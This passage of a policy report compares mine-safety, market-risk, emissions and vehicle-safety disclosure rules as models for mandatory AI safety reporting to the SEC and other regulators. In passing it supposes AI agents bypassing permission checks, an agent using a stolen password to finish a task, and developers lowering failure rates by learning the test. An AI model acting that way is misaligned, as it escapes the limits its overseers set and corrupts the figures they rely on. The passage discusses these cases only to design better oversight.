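In *Identification and generalizability in accounting research*, a discussion printed alongside the 2017 paper, Glaeser and Guay (2017) question how far the mine results apply to other disclosures. Moving already public safety figures into an SEC filing would probably have a smaller effect for AI. Reporters already cover frontier developers closely, and investors don't need to trace a chain of subsidiaries to learn that Anthropic makes Claude. Investors might learn more from a safety table filed by a conglomerate for which AI is one business among many, but the mine study found that share prices generally reacted more strongly when mining was the company's main business.

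The 8-K trigger would be worth copying because it depends on an inspector's order, so the company does not have to declare its own mine dangerous or decide whether the danger is material. The nearest AI equivalent would be a government order such as the one that forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models in June 2026. A rule could require an 8-K within four business days of any such order, with the date and the model's name, and let the company add that it disagreed.

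The counts in the periodic reports would be much harder to copy. The law requires MSHA to inspect underground mines at least four times a year and surface mines at least twice, and its inspectors apply the same definitions at every mine. An AI developer would mostly be counting violations it had identified itself, since the outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI don't issue citations. Lawmakers would probably need to create something like MSHA for AI before a table of these counts would be useful.

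Serious AI incidents are also too rare to measure a mandate's effect in the same way. Christensen and colleagues could detect a 13% fall in injuries because they had data from more than 10,000 mines. If five frontier developers had ten serious incidents a year between them, a 13% fall would be about one incident. Chance alone would often move the total by three, so a mandate could work without a detectable effect.

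A regulator could count more frequent warning signs instead, such as AI agents bypassing permission checks. Mine citations are warning signs of this kind, and researchers have long disputed how closely they track injuries. In mining, injury records made it possible to check whether work became safer as citations fell. Nobody could make the same check for a catastrophe that has never happened, so a developer might reduce its count of warning signs without becoming any less likely to cause a catastrophe.

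Using SEC forms would also leave out developers that don't report to the SEC. Section 1503 covered only about one in ten mines in the citation study. If safety work slowed AI research by anything close to the 7.1% fall in coal output per hour, developers might have another reason to stay private, and private developers would gain an advantage over public ones.

A safety table that investors don't strictly need can be politically vulnerable. The law firm Ogletree reported that a House committee approved a bill to repeal the mine disclosures in November 2017, but the bill did not become law. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (January 2026), SEC chairman Paul Atkins ordered a review of the SEC's main disclosure rules, which include the mine table, so that they would stop requiring companies to disclose immaterial information.

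Atkins could not abolish the mine disclosures himself, because Congress wrote the list of counts into the statute and companies had to start reporting them before the SEC had issued any rule. An AI safety table that the SEC created on its own authority would lack that protection.

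## Market-risk figures in annual reports

The SEC created another set of required risk figures on its own authority. Item 305 of Regulation S-K, its rulebook for the non-financial parts of company reports, requires companies to quantify their market risk, meaning what they could lose if interest rates, exchange rates or prices moved against them. Companies estimate these figures with their own models, whereas mine owners count what inspectors have already found. Item 305 is therefore a closer precedent for many AI safety figures.

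*Disclosure of Accounting Policies for Derivative Financial Instruments and Derivative Commodity Instruments* (1997) sets out the SEC's reasons for requiring market-risk figures. Companies were using far more derivatives, contracts whose value depends on some other price or rate. The face value of these contracts worldwide rose from $7.1 trillion in 1989 to $69.6 trillion in 1995, although the amount at risk was often far smaller. Some companies took unexpected losses, including Procter & Gamble, which lost $157 million on interest-rate contracts in 1994. That year a new accounting standard encouraged companies to publish figures on market risk, but SEC staff who reviewed the reports of about 500 companies found that many still did not.

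### Three ways to report one risk

A company can choose among three methods under Item 305. Suppose a US company owns a €100 million bond that matures in 2028. The euro is worth $1.10 and typically moves by about 0.5% a day.

| Method | What the company publishes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Table of exposures | Fair values and contract terms, grouped by the year in which the contracts mature | $110 million of euro bonds maturing in 2028, with their interest rate and fair value |
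| Sensitivity analysis | The loss from a chosen change in rates or prices, normally at least 10% | $11 million if the euro falls by 10%, to $0.99 |
| Value at risk | The loss that the company expects to exceed only rarely over a chosen period, normally with at least 95% confidence | $1.3 million in one day, with 99% confidence |

The value-at-risk figure means that the company expects to lose more than $1.3 million on only one trading day in 100. A 0.5% move is worth $0.55 million, and if daily moves follow a bell curve, the loss is more than 2.33 times that amount on 1% of days. At 95% confidence the figure would be $0.9 million, and over ten days at 99% confidence it would be about $4 million. A company could therefore correctly report the possible loss on the same bond in its 10-K as $0.9 million, $4 million or $11 million.

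Companies must describe their models and assumptions and explain any material change in method. They can use different methods for different risks. They can also publish the year's average, highest and lowest figures instead of the year-end figure, which makes it harder for competitors to work out the company's positions.

The rule also leaves out some risks, so a company that hedges can appear riskier than one that doesn't. Suppose two airlines each expect to buy $100 million of fuel next year, and one of them uses futures contracts to fix the price. If fuel falls by 10%, that airline loses $10 million on the contracts and saves the same amount on fuel. Its sensitivity analysis has to include the contracts but not the planned purchases, so the airline reports a possible $10 million loss. The other airline is more exposed to fuel prices but has no contracts to report. The SEC knew about this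 problem but decided that companies could not yet measure planned purchases reliably enough for a mandate, and told them to discuss the omission instead.

### Softer liability and a staggered start

The market-risk figures that Item 305 requires in a 10-K are filed, so the executives' certifications cover them. The auditor's opinion does not cover them because they must appear outside the financial statements.

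The SEC reduced the liability for these figures by declaring them forward-looking, so the safe harbour for forecasts covers them. It extended this protection to initial public offerings, and underwriters and outside reviewers can also rely on it. Under the SEC's Item 305, *Quantitative and qualitative disclosures about market risk* (2013), a company that follows the rule needs no further warnings to protect its figures, because the rule already requires it to disclose its assumptions and their limits.

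A company that honestly reported a market-risk figure of $1.3 million and then lost $5 million in a day would probably defeat a shareholder suit. If it had invented the figure, it would be very unlikely to have the same protection, because it would have misdescribed its model. The SEC could still act in either case.

The safe harbour for market-risk figures does not cover historical facts, such as the terms of a contract. Lawmakers could divide AI figures in the same way. A developer's estimate of how often its model will break rules when customers use it could have a safe harbour if the developer published its assumptions, while a count of past failures would carry ordinary liability.

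The SEC phased in the duty by experience and size. Banks and savings institutions of any size had to comply for financial years ending after 15 June 1997, because they probably already knew how to measure market risk. The same date applied to other companies worth more than $2.5 billion on 28 January 1997, the day the SEC adopted the rule. All other companies had another year. Companies did not have to cover material changes in quarterly reports until after their first annual disclosure.

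Issuers with less than $25 million in revenue and less than $25 million in public float were exempt. The SEC later widened the exemption. The Federal Register's *Smaller Reporting Company Regulatory Relief and Simplification* (2008) set the float limit at $75 million, and the SEC's *Smaller Reporting Company Definition* (2018) raised it to $250 million, or $700 million for companies with less than $100 million in revenue.

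The SEC expected compliance to take each company 80 hours on average, at $100 an hour, or about $40 million in total for some 5,000 companies. It had first assumed 40 hours at $40 an hour. It raised both numbers after companies complained, although none had supplied cost data.

### What investors did with the figures

Linsmeier, Thornton and colleagues (2002), in *The effect of mandated market risk disclosures on trading volume sensitivity*, measured how strongly each company's share trading volume responded to changes in rates and prices before and after its first Item 305 disclosure. When oil prices jump, for example, investors who disagree about what this means for a company trade with one another. If the company has disclosed how exposed it is, they should disagree less and trade less. Trading volume responded less to changes in interest rates, exchange rates and energy prices after the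 disclosures, even when the researchers controlled for other influences on trading.

The result suggests only indirectly that investors learned something from the disclosures, because a precise but wrong figure could also lead them to trade less. It may also be fragile. An earlier version of the study, *Do SEC Disclosures Reduce Investors' Disagreements About Firms*, used three samples of companies and found a consistent decline only for those exposed to commodity prices, with limited evidence for other risks.

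### Checking a figure against later losses

Value at risk has an advantage over the other two methods, because anyone who knows the company's daily results can test it. If a bank's 99% one-day figure is accurate, its losses should exceed that figure on 1% of trading days, or about 2.5 of the roughly 250 in a year. Comparing forecasts with later results is called backtesting.

Chance makes a single year's result hard to interpret. A bank with a perfect model still has about an 11% chance of five or more exceedances. A bank whose losses exceed its figure on 3% of days, three times as often as it says, has about a 13% chance of four or fewer. The Basel rules, which banking supervisors agreed internationally, allow for this. Up to four exceedances in 250 days raise no concern, five to nine can increase the capital a bank must hold, and with ten or more, supervisors presume the model is faulty.

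Overcautious figures pass this test easily. Suppose the bank's accurate figure is $10 million but it reports $20 million. If its daily results followed a bell curve, its losses would exceed the reported figure about once in 2,400 years. Even if its traders doubled their risk, losses would exceed the figure only two or three times a year. Investors would have learned almost nothing from the clean record about how much risk the bank was taking.

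An accurate model produces a year without an exceedance about 8% of the time, so one such year does not prove overcaution. The chance of three in a row is only about 1 in 1,900. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) collected the figures of Canada's largest banks over 7,354 trading days. Accurate models would have produced about 74 exceedances in that time, but the banks had two.

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002), in *How accurate are value-at-risk models at commercial banks*, used confidential daily data and found that large US banks also tended to be cautious in their risk estimates. But the losses that exceeded those estimates could be large and close together, particularly in the market turmoil of 1998. A simple statistical model that used only a bank's past trading results forecast its risk about as well as the bank's own detailed system.

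Item 305 does not guarantee that investors can run the test. A company that uses value at risk has to put the figure in context, but it can choose whether to publish the number of exceedances, the range of its actual gains and losses, or just the range of its value-at-risk figures over the year. A company with an embarrassing count can choose the last of these. A count of past exceedances is a historical fact, so the safe harbour probably doesn't cover it, and the option that would help investors most may also carry the most liability.

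### Do banks' figures predict anything?

Researchers disagree about how informative the published figures are. Philippe Jorion's 2002 study compared the value at risk that eight US banks disclosed between 1994 and 2000 with how much their trading revenue varied afterwards. Higher figures predicted more variable revenue, and Jorion concluded that investors could use them to compare banks. Liu, Ryan and Tan (2004) extended the work to more banks and found that the predictions improved over time and were better for technically sophisticated banks.

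Pérignon and Smith (2010) reached a much less favorable conclusion in *The level and quality of Value-at-Risk disclosure by commercial banks*. They built an index of how much banks in the US and abroad disclosed about value at risk from 1996 to 2005, and separately tested the accuracy of the figures. Banks disclosed more over time, but accuracy did not improve. The most popular method was historical simulation, which applies the price changes of, say, the past 250 days to today's portfolio and finds the loss that would have been exceeded on 1% of those days. Figures from this method contained very little information about how much trading revenue would vary. One likely reason is that a calm year keeps the figure low for some time after markets become volatile.

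The studies disagree partly because they used different tests. Jorion looked at quarterly revenue, so a bank's figure only had to distinguish broadly riskier quarters and banks from safer ones. Pérignon and Smith used a harder test, checking whether daily figures followed daily changes in risk. Size could also explain some of Jorion's result, because a bank with a large trading business will have both a higher value at risk and larger swings in revenue.

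Hirtle's *What Market Risk Capital Reporting Tells Us about Bank Risk* provides the best evidence on this point. She studied the capital that banks must hold against market risk, which they calculate largely from value at risk. When a bank's capital charge rose, its trading revenue usually became more volatile. Differences between banks' charges showed little about their risk beyond what the size of their trading accounts already showed. Published value at risk therefore seems more useful for following one bank over time than for ranking several, which weakens Jorion's conclusion about comparing banks.

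### The price of letting companies choose

The SEC knew that companies would be harder to compare if they could choose their methods. Some investors had asked it to set standard scenarios, such as a rise in interest rates of 15% or one percentage point, whichever was greater. The SEC refused because methods of managing risk were still developing. It expected to narrow the choice later and planned to reconsider the rule after three years.

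Nearly 30 years later, the copy of the rule that Deloitte stored in July 2026, *Subpart 229.300*, still has the same three methods. Once thousands of companies have built their reports around different methods, any common standard would force most of them to change, so a temporary choice of methods can easily become permanent.

The choice of method made compliance easier. Banks could report figures they already calculated, and a manufacturer with a few loans could fill in a table. But Roulstone (1999), in *Effect of SEC Financial Reporting Release No. 48*, compared 25 companies' reports before and after the rule and found that disclosure had improved but still varied widely in detail and clarity. Lin, Owens and Owers, in *The Association Between Market Risk Disclosure Reporting And Firm Risk*, found that companies using value at risk were riskier overall than those using sensitivity analysis.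 The method probably did not cause the risk, since companies with large trading businesses already had the systems for value at risk. An investor comparing figures across methods would therefore often be comparing different kinds of business as well.

The exposure table is the least sophisticated method but allows the best comparisons. An analyst can apply the same 10% fall in the euro to every company that publishes a table, but cannot recover the underlying contracts from a value-at-risk figure. Companies objected to the table because competitors could use the detail too.

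A regulator of AI developers could avoid the SEC's difficulty by requiring one common figure from the start and letting each developer add its own. The common figure might be a failure rate on a test the regulator chose. If someone developed a better test, the regulator would have to change one requirement instead of persuading every developer to abandon its preferred method.

Backtesting would also work for some AI figures. Suppose a developer predicts that its agents will break a rule in one session in 100,000, and customers run 10 million sessions in a quarter. The developer should find about 100 violations. If it found 160, its prediction was almost certainly too low. If it found three, the prediction may have been overcautious, or its monitors may have missed most of the violations. A bank rarely misses losses in this way, because it calculates its gains and losses every day. An examiner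 would therefore need to test the developer's monitors, for example by planting known violations, before giving it credit for a low count.

### Proposed changes in 2026

In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting far more companies from Item 305. Only large accelerated filers would have to provide the figures, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. The float threshold for that class would rise from $700 million to $2 billion. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) reports the SEC's estimate that about 81% of reporting companies would fall below the new threshold. The firm expects final rules in early 2027.

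The methods could change too. Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* lists Item 305 as a possible target of Atkins's wider review of Regulation S-K, but the SEC does not appear to have proposed rewriting it by early December.

The May plan would also keep every newly listed company from becoming a large accelerated filer for at least five years. Anthropic and SpaceX could therefore leave market-risk figures out of their annual reports until about 2031, despite being among the most valuable companies in the world. If the SEC required an AI safety table only from large accelerated filers, both companies would be exempt from it for just as long.

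## The SEC climate rule and emissions reporting

In March 2024 the SEC adopted a rule that would have made larger listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions. The rule has never taken effect, and in 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal it. It is still a useful precedent for AI, because the SEC had to decide who would report a contested non-financial number, how soon, who would check it and how much liability companies would face for it.

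The SEC proposed the rule in March 2022 and received more than 24,000 comments over two years, according to AP's *SEC moves to repeal rule that requires companies to report greenhouse gas* (2026). The commissioners adopted it 3-2 along party lines.

### What companies would have reported

Scope 1 emissions come directly from operations that a company owns or controls, such as its furnaces and trucks. Scope 2 emissions come from generating the electricity, steam, heat or cooling that it buys. Scope 3 covers the rest of its value chain, including suppliers and customers. The SEC first proposed requiring every listed company to report Scopes 1 and 2, and many to report Scope 3. According to Cooley PubCo (2024), a law firm's blog on securities rules, the final version dropped Scope 3 and required the other two only from larger companies whose emissions were material.

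A covered company would have reported each scope as a single total in carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts other gases according to how much they warm the planet. The totals would have excluded offsets, which are credits for cutting emissions elsewhere. The company could have chosen its own methods and assumptions but would have had to describe them.

Those choices could greatly change the figure. Suppose a company owns 40% of a cement works that another firm runs, and the works emits 1 million tonnes a year. The company's Scope 1 total includes 400,000 tonnes from the works if it counts by ownership share, and none if it counts only what it operates. It also buys 100,000 megawatt-hours of electricity from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and has contracts with wind farms for the same amount. Its Scope 2 figure is 40,000 tonnes based on the local grid, or zero based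 on the contracts. The company could therefore correctly report 440,000 tonnes or zero from these two sources, and readers would have to study its notes to know why.

Whether a company's emissions were material depended partly on how much it emitted. Emissions would be material if, for example, they were large enough to expose the company to new regulation likely to hurt its business, or if investors needed the figures to judge progress towards a target the company had to disclose. A carmaker facing a ban on petrol engines might have a material climate risk but no duty to report its factories' emissions.

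A company would usually have to measure its emissions to decide whether they were material, and the SEC acknowledged that some would pay for the measurement and then report nothing. A materiality condition on AI figures might similarly lead developers to run a test but not publish the result. The SEC instead used fixed thresholds of 1% in the financial statements for the costs of hurricanes, wildfires and other severe weather, which left companies much less room for judgement.

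The table gives the starting dates from Cooley PubCo's summary. Each year is the first financial year the duty would have covered, so the reports would have appeared the following year.

| Company | Most climate disclosures | Emissions, if material | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large accelerated filers (public float of $700 million or more) | 2025 | 2026 | 2029 | 2033 |
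| Other accelerated filers (float of $75 million to $700 million) | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 | Not required |
| Smaller reporting companies, emerging growth companies and companies below the float thresholds | 2027 | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Assurance is an independent check of the reported figure, and "limited" assurance involves less testing than "reasonable" assurance. The largest companies would have reported emissions for three years without assurance, then for four years with limited assurance before reasonable assurance began. Limited assurance was the most common kind on the voluntary market, and the firms that sell it would have had to expand. This may help explain the schedule, which seems slow given that many of these companies already published their emissions.

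The assurance provider had to be independent and have expertise in emissions, but it did not have to be an accountant. A firm that had helped calculate a company's emissions figure would have struggled to qualify as independent, so some companies would have paid two firms. If a company dismissed its provider, it had to disclose any disagreement over measurement, even one they had resolved. An AI rule could usefully copy this provision, so that the public would learn when a developer dropped an evaluator that had disputed a safety figure. The voluntary agreements with METR and others do not guarantee such disclosure.

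### The dispute over filing

Companies were arguing about liability before the SEC proposed its climate rule. When the SEC asked for public comment on climate disclosure in 2021, the law firm Davis Polk identified liability protection as one of the main questions. The options were a safe harbour, furnishing the information rather than filing it, or reporting it on a separate form outside the 10-K and 10-Q.

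Part of the disagreement over the rule was narrow. Business Roundtable, which represents the chief executives of large US companies, accepted in *The Proposed SEC Climate Disclosure Rule* (2022) that Scope 1 and 2 figures could be appropriate to consider. But it wanted companies to furnish them rather than file them, and on a later schedule than the annual report. Companies usually calculate their emissions by multiplying the fuel they burned by a standard factor, rather than measuring gas as it leaves a chimney, and the data can arrive months after the accounts close.

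The SEC's 2022 proposal considered furnishing as an alternative, but the final rule treated all the climate disclosures as filed. The SEC reasoned that the disclosures should have the same status as other business and financial information because investors need them to understand a company's results and prospects. Section 18 would therefore have applied, and so would Section 11 whenever the figures became part of a registration statement. The rule also required foreign companies to put late figures in an amended annual report. They could not avoid filed status by using Form 6-K, which companies normally furnish.

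The Roundtable did better on timing. A company could leave emissions out of its 10-K and put them in its next second-quarter 10-Q, so a large company on a calendar year would have reported its 2026 emissions by about August 2027.

The SEC also created a safe harbour for plans for adapting to a low-carbon economy, analyses of future scenarios, internal carbon prices, and targets, all of which it treated as forward-looking. The safe harbour did not protect historical facts within those disclosures. The 2022 proposal had included a safe harbour for Scope 3 emissions figures, but the SEC removed it when it dropped Scope 3 reporting. Neither the proposal nor the final rule included one for Scope 1 and 2 figures.

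The SEC climate rule would, somewhat oddly, have protected a company's target for 2035, even in an initial public offering, but not its estimate of last year's emissions. The SEC's market-risk rule, by contrast, protected figures that companies had estimated with their own models, because they concerned possible future losses. An AI failure rate is much closer to an emissions figure, because it describes the past but the developer has to make many debatable choices to calculate it.

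The rule gave companies some protection by allowing reasonable estimates. A company that stated its method and assumptions would probably not have made a false statement merely because a better method later produced a different total. But this protection would not have helped a company that misplaced a decimal point in a prospectus.

The SEC rule would also have exempted providers of limited assurance from expert liability under Section 11, so they would only have had to write a letter acknowledging that the company was using their report. This may have made firms more willing to do the work. But underwriters could not have relied on the providers as experts, and the SEC accepted that underwriters might have to do more checking of their own.

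CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Materiality Under the SEC's Climate Risk Rule* (2024) argued that many companies would have been better off under the rule, because they had already published climate reports on their websites for years without the rigour of an SEC filing or the protection of the safe harbour. The argument is good for targets and plans but weaker for the emissions figure itself, since filing it would have added liability under Sections 18 and 11 to the existing liability under Rule 10b-5. The better reason to expect fewer lawsuits is that a company would probably make fewer mistakes in a figure it prepared for filing.

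### How the rule stalled

Business groups and Republican state attorneys general sued over the rule almost immediately, and the cases went to the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest. The SEC suspended the rule on 4 April 2024 while the court considered it. On 27 March 2025, with Republicans now in control of the SEC, the commissioners voted to stop defending the rule.

That left the court with a rule the SEC no longer supported. In July 2025 the agency said it would not reconsider the rule and asked the judges to decide the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eighth Circuit Tells SEC to Defend Climate Rules or Fix Them* (2025). The judges refused, and on 12 September they put the case on hold until the SEC either resumed its defence or reconsidered the rule through public notice and comment.

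The SEC proposed to rescind the whole rule on 29 May 2026, and comments closed on 3 August. The commission does not appear to have made a final decision by early December. Repeal looks likely, because the commission had three Republican members and no Democrats when it made the proposal. No court has ruled on whether the rule was lawful, and no company has had to file a figure under it.

### Whether the SEC has the authority

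The main legal question is how much disclosure the SEC can require without new legislation from Congress. The Securities Act lists 32 items for a registration statement, such as a company's capital structure and its directors' pay. It also lets the SEC require "such other information" as is "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". The Exchange Act sets out 12 categories of information for companies that list their shares, and lets the SEC decide how much detail they must give.

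The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) interprets the agency's power to require disclosure narrowly. It argues that any added item must be comparable to the ones Congress listed, which all concern a company's business or finances. If usefulness to some investors were enough, the SEC could demand disclosure on any subject. It also argues that detailed rules for a single kind of risk push companies to manage that risk in a particular way, which intrudes on the states' control of corporate law. It says that requiring companies to report emissions only when they are material does not solve this problem, because companies would have to measure their emissions to find out whether they were material.

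Opponents of the rule had made similar arguments in court. Cato Institute's *Iowa v. SEC* describes a brief filed jointly by the libertarian think tank and Andrew Vollmer, a former deputy general counsel of the SEC. The brief accused the agency of taking one phrase out of context. Davis Polk's *Amid storm of controversy, SEC adopts final climate disclosure rules* reports that Commissioner Mark Uyeda cited the major questions doctrine in his 2024 dissent. Under that doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress for rules of great significance.

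The SEC gave the best reply in a brief it later abandoned. Fenwick's *SEC Files Brief in Support of Climate Disclosure Rules* summarises the SEC's argument that Congress expected investors to protect their own interests if they had fair disclosure, and so deliberately let the SEC require disclosures beyond those listed in the statute. The SEC declined to require broad environmental disclosure in the 1970s but, according to Cooley PubCo, it explained that few investors then wanted the information or thought it useful. On that account, the SEC always had the power, but the evidence about investors changed.

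The text of the Securities Act seems to favour the reply to the 2026 proposal. "Such other information" is a broad phrase, and the proposal relies on the words "of comparable character", which come from an Exchange Act provision about replacing items that do not apply to a class of companies. The proposal has a stronger argument under the Exchange Act, which governs annual reports and has no equally broad phrase in its list for newly listed companies. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide the best reading of a statute without deferring to the agency, so neither of the SEC's positions would bind a judge.

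An SEC rule on AI safety metrics would be easier to defend if it covered only frontier developers. A rule that made every listed company report on the safety of its AI would invite the same objections as the climate rule. In its 2026 proposal, the SEC accepts that it has required disclosures tailored to the risks of a particular industry, and a safeguard failure rate concerns the product that a developer sells. Developers also already calculate such rates, whereas the SEC complained that many companies would have no other use for emissions data.

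The current commissioners would probably not adopt even the narrower rule. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind The Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) reproduces Uyeda's statement on the repeal, in which he said that Congress "knows how to direct the Commission" when it wants non-financial issues regulated. A later commission could disagree, but it would have to explain why, and opponents would quote the 2026 proposal against it. Under either reading, a figure would also have to matter to investors, so the SEC could not justify requiring it by the danger to everyone else. A short statute naming the figures, like the one for mines, would remove most of these problems, though companies could still bring First Amendment claims.

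The SEC expects companies to keep meeting investors' demand for climate information voluntarily. Voluntary reporting has a mixed record. In a 2021 survey, only 30% of North American companies reported all three scopes of emissions, although Scope 3 is by far the hardest to calculate.

### Whether reporting cuts emissions

Because nobody reported under the SEC's rule, the evidence on whether reporting emissions changes companies' behaviour comes from other mandates. Britain has required listed companies incorporated in the UK to include their emissions in their annual reports since 2013. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies with similar European companies that had no such duty, before and after the change. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative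 to the others, and their gross margins did not change significantly.

The study used emissions data from the European Union's carbon trading system, which already recorded emissions for each industrial site. Companies therefore could not have produced the fall by changing what they wrote in their annual reports. The study also resembles the mine research, because much of the information was public before the mandate and companies only had to add it up and present it to their shareholders.

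Timing is again the main difficulty, because in April 2013 Britain also introduced a minimum carbon price for power generators, which would have cut their emissions with or without the reports. Any estimate of the reports' effect has to separate it from that of the carbon price, and the 8% is more convincing for industries that the carbon price did not cover.

Since 2010 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required industrial facilities that emit more than about 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year to measure and report their emissions, and it publishes each facility's figures. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that facilities cut their emissions by 7.9% after the data became public. He attributes much of the fall to managers seeing for the first time how their plants compared with similar ones. Worry about future climate laws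 seems to have given them a reason to act on the comparison.

Disclosure can also move emissions from one plant to another. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (2021), Yang, Muller and Liang studied power plants under the same programme and found that reporting plants cut their emission rates by about 7%. But companies that owned both reporting and non-reporting plants shifted some emissions to the latter. Measuring only the reporting plants would therefore overstate the benefit.

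An AI developer could similarly move risky work to a model or an affiliate outside the reporting rule, so a mandate would need to cover the whole company.

Benchmarking also requires comparable figures, and developers that run different tests do not have them. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a real fall in total emissions reduces harm, but a fall in a failure rate may only mean that the developer has learned how to do well on the test.

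### California's first reporting deadline

California has passed its own emissions reporting law, the Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act (SB 253). It covers US companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. Unlike the SEC's rule, the act has no materiality condition and applies to private companies, so a company cannot avoid reporting by staying off the stock market.

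The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which runs the scheme, had planned to collect the first Scope 1 and 2 reports on 10 August 2026. In June it postponed the deadline to 10 November so that it could clarify its regulation. The final version took effect on 12 October, 29 days before the new deadline, according to Legal 500's *SB 253 Is Official* (2026).

CARB made first-year reporting easy. A company could submit an existing annual report, or whatever it had already given to another programme, according to National Law Review's *California Defers Scope 1 and Scope 2 GHG Reporting Deadline* (2026). CARB's own template was optional, and the agency waived the limited assurance that the act requires. Companies did not have to explain their methods, according to Mondaq's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026). This saved companies a lot of work, but it let the company with the cement works send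 California either of its two totals without saying how it had calculated them.

CARB's most generous concession was for companies that had no emissions data. A company that was neither collecting data nor planning to on 5 December 2024 could send a signed letter saying so and report nothing. Such an exemption could easily reward companies for not measuring their emissions, since those that had measured them had to report them. CARB limited this problem by setting the cut-off at the date it announced the policy, so a company that stopped measuring afterwards could not use the exemption. An AI law that excused developers from reporting tests they had never run would need the same kind of cut-off, or some developers would stop running them.

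In October CARB sent companies that might be covered a written reminder of the deadline, according to Crowell & Moring's *CA SB 253* (2026). The main uncertainty was how the Ninth Circuit would rule on a challenge it had been considering since January. The court ruled on 9 November, the day before reports were due, and left the duty to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions in force.

The same ruling went against the Scope 3 duty, which was to begin in 2027. Mondaq's *CARB Previews Next Phase Of SB 253* (2026) reports that CARB planned to start with five of the 15 standard categories, including purchased goods, waste and business travel, partly because they have better data. Companies would also have disclosed what share of each figure came from supplier data, which would have shown readers how much of it was estimated. Because of the ruling, this phase-in may never happen.

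CARB's staff aim to publish the first year's results within 90 days of the deadline, by early February 2027. The results will include the letters from companies that did not report, so customers and investors can see which billion-dollar companies had not been measuring their emissions. A public list of frontier developers that had never run a particular safety test might be just as informative, and would not require anyone to agree on what counts as a good score.

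## Vehicle-safety reports and the Cruise case

Since 2003, carmakers have sent quarterly safety counts to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls. The counts do not go to investors. Regulators have since set stricter reporting rules for self-driving cars. The operator Cruise left a vital fact out of its reports and then faced action from regulators, prosecutors and shareholders.

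### Early-warning reports

Congress passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act in 2000, after Firestone tyres came apart on Ford Explorers in crashes that killed more than 200 Americans. The companies had received claims about the tyres well before NHTSA opened an investigation. The act therefore lets the agency collect warning signs before anyone has proved a defect.

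Each quarter a manufacturer must report to NHTSA how many property-damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports (accounts of faults from dealers, technicians and others) it has received for each model, sorted by the part involved. It must also list every claim of death or injury and send copies of field reports that did not come from dealers. The counts might show that complaints about one model's brakes have doubled, but NHTSA would have to ask for more information to trace those complaints to particular cars.

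Small manufacturers report much less. According to NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting*, the full duties start at 5,000 light vehicles a year, and smaller carmakers report only claims that involve deaths. NHTSA raised the threshold from 500 in 2009. The full duties start at 100 a year for buses, and they apply to every maker of child seats.

NHTSA automatically keeps warranty claims, field reports and consumer complaints confidential, but it can publish the death and injury claims and the property-damage counts unless a manufacturer successfully requests confidentiality. The reports are slow. Figures for July to September 2026 were due on 2 December, so a fault that appeared in July could have taken five months to show up in the counts.

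### How NHTSA missed the ignition-switch defect

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving. When that happened, the engine shut off and the power steering, power brakes and airbags stopped working. GM recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States, and its compensation fund had approved 114 death claims by June 2015.

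The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) reports that GM submitted about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the recalled models between 2003 and 2013. About 90 of the death and injury reports involved at least one death.

NHTSA's reporting categories hid the pattern. The form had 24 codes, although an average vehicle may have over 15,000 components. GM filed one employee's account of a knee knocking the key and stalling the car under "Engine and Engine Cooling", a very similar account under "Electrical", and a service bulletin about the same fault under "Steering". NHTSA did not tell manufacturers which code to use, and its staff said some companies wrote "strange odor" to avoid reporting a fire.

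NHTSA had the explanation in its files. After a fatal crash in a 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt, a Wisconsin state trooper noticed that the ignition switch was in the accessory position. He or she searched NHTSA's website, found five complaints about Cobalts switching off, and concluded that the key had probably turned and prevented the airbags from deploying. GM sent NHTSA the trooper's report but coded the crash as involving none of the listed parts. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the documents in 2007, but neither recorded the link between the switch and the airbags.

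That November an agency panel considered a proposal to investigate airbag failures in Cobalts and Saturn Ions. The proposal linked the failures to four deaths and 29 crashes, but the panel declined to investigate, partly because staff misunderstood when airbags should deploy. From 2012 GM sent most of its documents as .docx files, which NHTSA's screening software could not read. Staff reviewed only one of 13 potentially relevant airbag reports before the recall.

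NHTSA also did little to check what companies filed. The head of its defects office told the auditors that it relied on the "honor system". It had never used its power to inspect manufacturers' records, and its requests for the documents behind the counts had fallen from about 23 a year to four. Honda left out about 1,700 death and injury claims, and NHTSA took action only after the company reported itself. Honda paid $70 million in penalties in January 2015.

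The counts had some value. When NHTSA compared 22 models with possible airbag problems in 2011, the Cobalt ranked second for injuries and fourth for deaths. But the agency's statistical tests had no baseline for the figures expected without a defect, so analysts could not tell a real warning from chance. The DOT Office of Inspector General later found that the defects office had restructured itself and modernised its data systems.

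Federal prosecutors examined whether GM had told NHTSA everything it knew, which the audit had not done. In September 2015, GM agreed to forfeit $900 million to settle a criminal case over concealing the defect. Investors who sued over the company's claims about vehicle safety obtained a $300 million settlement, according to BLB&G's *New York State Teachers' Retirement System v. General Motors*.

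An AI regulator could easily repeat the problem with the codes. If an AI agent used a stolen password to finish a task, one developer might file the event as a security breach and another as a loss of control, and neither category's total would look alarming. Worked examples for each category and a short written account of each serious incident would help.

### Crash reports for self-driving cars

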